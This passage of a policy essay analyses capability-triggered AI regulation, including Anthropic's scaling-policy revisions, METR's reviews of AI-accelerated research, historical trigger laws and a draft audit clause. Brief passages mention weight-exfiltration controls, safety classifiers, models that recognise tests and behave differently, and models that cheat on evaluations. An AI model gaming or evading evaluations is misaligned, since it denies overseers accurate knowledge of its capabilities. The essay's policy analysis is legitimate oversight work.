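Under the third step, doubt was enough to start the duty, but under the American drug import law it prevented any action, because the Secretary first had to be sure of safety.

The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from criminals and other attackers who lack a state's resources. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff a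 chance to notice.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that in internal tests Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons (reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). But Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model required the safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

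That July, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use a computer. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, since knowing the biology is only part of making a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

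A government certifier would have had the same trouble. If a statute had required a finding that a model "can" help a novice make a biological weapon, an honest agency might have refused to certify in 2025 and might still be refusing. The companies acted because they treated doubt as enough reason to act. This was practical, since Anthropic found that it could apply the safeguards at reasonable cost. Developers would fight much harder against a ban that started on doubt alone, because they can rarely prove that a capable model is harmless.

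### Why the tests disappoint

A test is useful only while some models fail it. Once every new model passes, testers have to write a harder one.

Results also depend on how thoroughly testers draw out a model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, which can make a model look weaker than it is. The policy had also called for a sixfold margin of scale, to give warning well before a model became dangerous, but the company said its methods could not confidently predict such a margin. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but they occurred even though it had full access to its own models and had written the policy itself.

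Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. These are the ones that matter most for a trigger.

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed, poorer tests; it had just finished one round three days late |
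| March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically speeding up AI progress | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
| February 2026 | Goals and risk reports replace the commitment to pause | Ambiguous tests, slow governments and safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone |
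| April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger more closely |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under the Level 3 standard. The change may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop. But the company relaxed a safeguard just before it would have become binding, which a developer could not do under a statute.

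The change of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking, according to Firstpost.

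The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that dropping a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it, but that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

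Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company could have made its original promise conditional on what others did. It now has a few such commitments. The argument is also a good reason to put a trigger in a statute, which would bind every developer at once. A voluntary trigger is weakest when the required safeguard is expensive, because the company that must pay for it can also rewrite the policy.

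### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The main decisions of 2026 concerned AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research work. It said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it issued the rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold but covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage.

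The present threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better algorithms triple what developers get out of it, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. For this second test, it must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

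The April clarification made a large difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls from that October in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is very loose evidence, but if "doubling" had meant researchers' productivity, the company would probably have crossed the threshold already.

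Most of what outsiders know about the real pace of AI-assisted research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because of a weak staff survey. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards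 thinking they had not.

METR reviewed the August report during an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data that ended in late October. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the increase. But they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. If a statute set the threshold at a factor of two, a certifier could use the same evidence to defend a finding that the company had crossed it or that it had not.

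On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the announcement was in a filing for the company's planned sale of shares, and he found no separate announcement on its website. Eight days earlier, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the announcement concerned the company's overall direction rather than a single model.

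Letting a certifier rely on expectations avoids a serious delay, because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing did not specify which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Carmakers could sue the Environmental Protection Agency over a forecast it relied on in 1972 and make the agency explain its assumptions, but the public has no such right against Anthropic.

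Crossing the threshold also seems to have triggered very little. The company's plan at this point includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, better testing of its safeguards and outside review of its risk reports, but it does not appear to include a pause. Most of these measures were already goals in February, and METR was already reviewing the reports.

Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allows such a pause but does not seem to have required it, so this was a fresh decision by the company's leaders. The pause applies to releases but not to development, which chief executive Dario Amodei still thinks it would be neither feasible nor desirable to stop.

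### Training compute as the condition

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by using training compute instead, because measuring it doesn't require getting a model to show what it can do. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

Training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) describes four ways to build a very capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an existing model, or let the finished model use far more computing power when it answers, which needs no extra training. In Ansari's example, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, a hundredth as much, if the model tries many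 answers or reasons for longer. That model would be well below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Better algorithms have a similar effect. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the scale that matters for capability grows ninefold while the compute an inspector could count only triples.

Compute still works as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends a way to replace both the metric and the cutoff. A law could use compute to decide which developers must submit models for testing, and a capability finding to decide when the heavier duties start. It would also need a provision, like the EU's designation power, to cover a small model that turned out to be unusually capable.

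### What outsiders can test

METR's work shows how much an outside certifier would depend on the company. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In the eleven-week study, METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

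According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment for this work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and publishing such details could undermine safety. A government agency could avoid this problem by giving the full evidence to a judge in confidence, which a nonprofit working under a voluntary agreement cannot do.

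American government testers cannot yet replace METR. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so the pace of AI research is largely outside its focus. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that the Center has no power to make companies report incidents or to enforce anything. Outside evaluators, including national safety institutes, also often get less access than a company's own testers. The Center can test a model with public weights without permission, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model.

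Amodei wants legislation to change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. It also proposes "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These evaluators would see forecasts and unreleased models that the public cannot. But they would still have to measure the pace of progress, and METR, with much better access than any government tester is known to have had, could only place it between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate.

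## What the cases share, and a draft AI clause tested against them

A law needs a condition that is easier to measure than the pace of AI progress, but poor measurement was rarely the main reason the older laws disappointed. The table lists ten cases. The years run from each law's passage to the first certificate, unless the table gives another event.

| Law | Condition | Certifier | Years | Backstop | Firms' response | Outcome |
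|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade embargo, 1810 | Britain or France stops harming American trade | President | 0.5 | No | A ship sailed before the ban was certain; the cargo's claimant fought the seizure | Court upheld a seizure under a false certificate |
| Import surcharge, 1974 | Large balance-of-payments deficit | President | 51 | No | Importers paid and sued | Trade court rejected the finding; appeal apparently open |
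| North Dakota abortion ban, 2007 | Supreme Court judgment makes the ban enforceable | Attorney general | 15 | No | Clinic sued and opened a site in Minnesota | Ban never took effect |
| Free preventive care, 2010 | Panel awards an A or B grade | Expert panel | Repeats with each grade | No | Insurers paid; two businesses sued | Court upheld it; panel later stalled |
| Pennsylvania impairment ratings, 1996 | New edition of a medical guide | Medical association | 12, to the disputed edition | No | Employers used the ratings to limit benefits | Court struck it down |
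| Drug imports, 2000 | No added risk and lower costs | Health secretary | 20 | No | Manufacturers sued and would not sell | No state had imported drugs by October 2026 |
| New Jersey smart guns, 2002 | One dealer receives one production model | Attorney general | Never | No | Dealers dropped the gun after threats | State repealed the ban |
| California microstamping, 2007 | No patent restrictions | State justice department | 6 | No | Makers submitted no new models | Court blocked it; state rewrote it |
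| Car emissions, 1970 | Delay if technology is unavailable | EPA administrator | 2, to the first suspension | Duty had fixed dates | Makers sought delays and built converters | Full limits late; interim limits worked |
| EU high-risk AI rules, 2025 proposal | Standards and other aids are adequate | European Commission | Never | Yes | Large firms wanted dates, small ones a trigger | Legislators chose fixed dates |

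### Valid laws that did not work

Courts mostly upheld triggers when the legislature had written the duty itself and a public official, or experts working under one, determined when it applied. Pennsylvania lost because a private association could rewrite the formula without any public check. In the surcharge and abortion cases, judges objected to what the official had done but did not strike down the trigger. A valid trigger does not ensure that a law works. The drug import law easily survived its constitutional challenge but has still not led to any shipments.

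The drug law stalled because nothing happened if the Secretary did not act, and certifying could only bring him blame. The gun laws were weak because the companies that would bear the duty, or their customers, could keep the condition from being met. Presidents acted quickly in 1810 and 2026 because they wanted the result, and nobody had to check their findings before the certificates took effect.

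The laws on preventive care and car exhausts most clearly changed what firms did, but they had little else in common. The health panel already graded medical services routinely, so it did not have to make one exceptional decision under political pressure. Carmakers faced a duty that would start if officials said nothing.

These ten cases can show how triggers fail but not how often, because triggers that work quietly, like deadlines that firms meet, leave little to study. The explanations are also uncertain, because each rests on one or two cases. Drug imports, for example, might have failed even under a perfect clause, since Canada did not want to sell.

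### The clause

This draft for Congress contains the audit duty from the opening example. It assumes the rest of the bill defines "frontier developer" and "independent audit". The numbers are placeholders, except for the 11 hours in (b)(2), which comes from the timing calculation below.

> **(a) Duty.** Starting twelve months after the date of a certificate under this section, each frontier developer shall obtain an independent safety audit every year.
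>
> **(b) Condition.** The condition holds if a frontier developer's model, in a trial under the published protocol,
> (1) raises the success rate of people without biological training at the reference laboratory tasks by at least 20 percentage points, compared with similar people who use only the internet; or
> (2) completes, without human help, at least 80% of the reference cyber tasks that take a skilled professional 11 hours.
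>
> **(c) Trials.** The Secretary of Commerce shall publish the protocol before any trial begins. The Secretary shall start a trial of each frontier developer's most capable model, released or not, every year under (b)(1) and every three months under (b)(2). Developers shall provide the necessary access.
>
> **(d) Decision.** Within six months after the day a trial is due to start, the Secretary shall certify that the condition holds or publish a finding that it does not. The Secretary shall certify if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the condition holds.
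>
> **(e) Default.** If the Secretary does neither in time, this section applies as if the Secretary had issued a certificate on the last permitted day.
>
> **(f) Reasons.** The Secretary shall publish the scores and reasons for each decision. The Secretary may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or copy a developer's methods, but shall describe the withheld evidence and give a reviewing court the full record.
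>
> **(g) Backstop.** If the duty in (a) has not started by 1 January 2030, it starts on that day.
>
> **(h) Revocation.** The Secretary may withdraw a certificate only after public comment and a finding that the trial result was wrong. A withdrawal does not affect (g).
>
> **(i) Severability.** If a court holds any of subsections (b) to (f) invalid, the rest of this section remains in effect and the duty in (a) starts on the date in (g).

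### The condition and who certifies it

The surcharge case is the best argument for putting numbers in (b). Congress left "balance-of-payments deficits" undefined, and judges were still arguing over its meaning half a century later. A vague AI condition could be disputed within days. Just after Anthropic said it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside METR's report and thought the company had already met it.

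A public condition also removes differences between companies' own policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026 on a cyber test called TLO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the test in two of ten attempts, so the company classified the model as "High" risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered no step under Anthropic's scaling policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. Under (b)(2), either company's model could start the same duty for both.

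A precise test can still be wrong, because the protocol has to fix how much work a model may do on each task, and no amount is the natural choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 2.5 million for one of its estimates. The Secretary could make the condition easier or harder to meet by choosing the budget and the tasks, much as the medical association could have done by rewriting its formula. Publishing the protocol in advance at least stops the Secretary from choosing it after seeing the scores.

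In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court upheld the health panel's role because a politically accountable official could overrule it, which supports making the Secretary the certifier. The case also shows a drawback, since the panel then went twenty months without considering a recommendation. Subsection (d) therefore starts the clock on the day a trial is due, even if no one runs the trial.

### Deadlines, silence and reasons

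Montgomery County could not force a decision on drug imports because Congress had set no date for one. The deadline in (d) would give a court something to enforce, but it could also rush the judgment. Six months is generous for the cyber tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organisation's software evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, including repairs to broken tasks and checks for models that cheat. Laboratory trials with human novices take much longer, and six months may be too short for some of them.

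The default in (e) copies the most useful feature of the 1970 car law, under which the duty stayed in place if officials said nothing. But it would also let a Secretary who wants audits, but does not want to defend a finding, start them by missing the deadline. One developer could also trigger the default, and with it the duty for all its competitors, by blocking access to its model, so the bill would need a separate penalty for refusing access. These are real drawbacks, but an unnecessary audit is preferable to a twenty-year wait.

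Madison offered one sentence of evidence in 1810, and California's microstamping certificate gave almost no reasons. Subsection (f) requires more, and METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a model. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But an agency that explains itself gives developers more material for a lawsuit, and describing withheld evidence may reveal part of it.

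### Start dates, withdrawal and what survives a lawsuit

The *Aurora*'s cargo left Liverpool with too little time for anyone aboard to learn whether the ban would apply. The twelve-month wait in (a) prevents that kind of surprise and gives developers time to find auditors, but models continue to improve in the meantime.

The EU proposal supports the backstop in (g), because its fixed dates limited how long the Commission could delay. The backstop has a political drawback, because a legislator who would accept audits only if models became dangerous has to accept them in 2030 regardless.

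Subsection (h) makes it difficult to withdraw a certificate, unlike the health scheme, in which a new panel can vote to change an old grade. Mehta gives a reason to be cautious about easy withdrawal, using an example from finance. American regulators tightened their framework for designating systemically important institutions in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of it in 2026. An AI certificate could also be issued or withdrawn depending on who wins elections. But if better safeguards made the audits pointless, the Secretary could not stop them under (h), and Congress would have to pass another law.

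Vermont risked losing the whole drug import law by attacking its certification clause. Subsection (i) of the draft AI clause sets out what judges should do if a similar challenge arises. A developer that defeats the trigger would delay the duty until 2030, which is awkward but better than losing the duty altogether.

### Congress, a state and the EU

The clause fits federal proposals already in circulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. Under either arrangement, the Secretary should formally adopt the result, because *Braidwood* and *Consumers' Research* both make an unsupervised private certificate risky.

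A state should replace the Secretary with one of its own agencies and put the pass marks in the statute, which matters most in New York. The agency could treat a federal trial as evidence and adopt dated versions of the federal protocol. Few states have the staff to run their own trials, so the default would be more likely to take effect. Federal law could also override the state's, although Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills would displace stronger state laws.

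In the EU, Parliament and Council would have to write the duty, the pass marks and the backstop date into the regulation, because they cannot delegate its essential elements. The Commission could then certify the condition after an alert from the scientific panel. Its decision should go through the usual objection period, which would add at least three months.

### How early to set the threshold

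The clause allows six months for certification and twelve for preparation. One way to estimate how models might progress in those eighteen months is by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon on its cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

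Growth during a delay is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. An 18-month delay with a 4.7-month doubling time allows about 3.8 doublings, or roughly 14-fold growth. Suppose Congress wants audits running before any model can handle cyber tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. It should set the threshold at about 11 hours, which is 160 divided by 14.

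| Rate of progress | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Threshold for a 160-hour danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 9.4 months | 3.8 times | 42 hours |
| AISI's estimate | 4.7 months | 14 times | 11 hours |
| Twice the estimate | 2.35 months | About 200 times | 47 minutes |

An early threshold is uncontroversial in principle. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would justify a pause. It is harder to decide how large the buffer should be, because doubling an exponential growth rate squares the growth factor over the same period.

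AISI's own estimates illustrate the problem. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months, which would give a threshold of 34 hours. Three months later a new estimate cut that by two thirds, and two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. METR (2026) described a longer and slower trend on mostly software tasks, with a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Progress could easily be faster in future if AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. However, the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats a plateau before 2030 as plausible.

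Congress can choose the length of the delay, though not the rate of AI progress. If it allowed three months for certification and six for preparation, the threshold would rise from 11 hours to 42, as much as if AI progress slowed by half. Quarterly trials would lengthen the delay by up to three months for a model that crosses the line just after a trial. The full three months would raise the growth to 22 times and lower the threshold to 7 hours. The EU's objection period would have the same effect.

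Mehta proposes that regulators measure progress over periods matched to AI's doubling times, and that controls tighten immediately when a model crosses a declared threshold. A statute could adopt the first idea by having the agency recalculate the 11-hour threshold each year. But the agency could then move the threshold by a factor of three, without changing the tasks, by choosing between an 8-month and a 4.7-month estimate of the doubling time.

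### Errors in the yardstick

The arithmetic is less exact than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a similar error in the cyber test, the true value of the 11-hour mark could be anywhere from 5 to 25 hours.

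Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to avoid very low thresholds, since models could pass them without becoming much more capable.

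Another problem is measuring performance on long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An 11-hour threshold would have been within the reliable range of METR's older test, but the 160-hour danger that the threshold is supposed to anticipate was far outside it.

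People disagree most about whether these tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. A real attack on a company's network is presumably messy as well, but the ratios for research may not apply to hacking.

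This disagreement affects whether audits would start in time. Naam's reconstruction of METR's measure puts the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. If cyber horizons were similar, models would already have passed the 11-hour threshold, and at AISI's rate they would reach 160 hours around September 2027. A clause passed in January 2027, with its first trial that month, could start audits in July 2028, about ten months too late. But if real attacks are harder than the test by Naam's factor of 33, models would need another five doublings, or about two years, and the audits would start in time.

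### Why not just set a date?

An obvious objection is that Congress could start the audits on a fixed date and let an official postpone them for good cause, as it did for car exhausts. Nobody would need to measure a time horizon, developers and auditors could plan, and the duty would begin if officials did nothing. The clause already contains a fixed date in (g), so its trials and certificates can only make the audits start earlier, which Congress could do more simply by choosing an earlier date. EU legislators dropped the Commission's trigger for much the same reason.

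Setting a date requires today's legislators to guess when the danger will arrive, and reasonable guesses differ by years. If the date they choose is too late, only a new law can bring it forward, whereas a trigger can start the duties earlier without another vote. A power to postpone helps only when the date is too early. It also tends to shift attention from whether the public is in danger to whether firms are ready, as happened with the carmakers.

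The objection holds for audits. Holding an audit a year too early wastes some money, which is a smaller problem than holding it a year too late and missing the models it was meant for. The first trial under the clause might well produce a certificate anyway. Congress should set a date no later than January 2028, which Illinois has already chosen. It should allow only short postponements, for individual developers that have met countable milestones, and impose an interim duty such as an internal safety review.

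A start date still has to come soon enough. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after eighteen months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. At AISI's rate, there would also be fourteenfold growth in that time. The bill would partly compensate by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

The answer is different for a ban on releasing models that pass a dangerous capability test. A ban that starts too early could keep useful and harmless models from the public, so legislators cannot sensibly pick a date for it years ahead. It also needs far less preparation than an audit, since a developer can stop a release without hiring anyone. If the Secretary had one month to decide and the ban took effect as soon as the decision was made, the horizon would grow by only about 16% during the delay, and Congress could set the threshold at 138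 hours instead of 11. Fewer harmless models would cross that threshold, provided someone had built a test that works at that length.

An AI clause would have to drop the backstop, because an unconditional ban in 2030 would make no sense. It would also need a softer default. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the law could hold back the tested model for a few weeks while a court ordered a decision, and leave every other model on sale.
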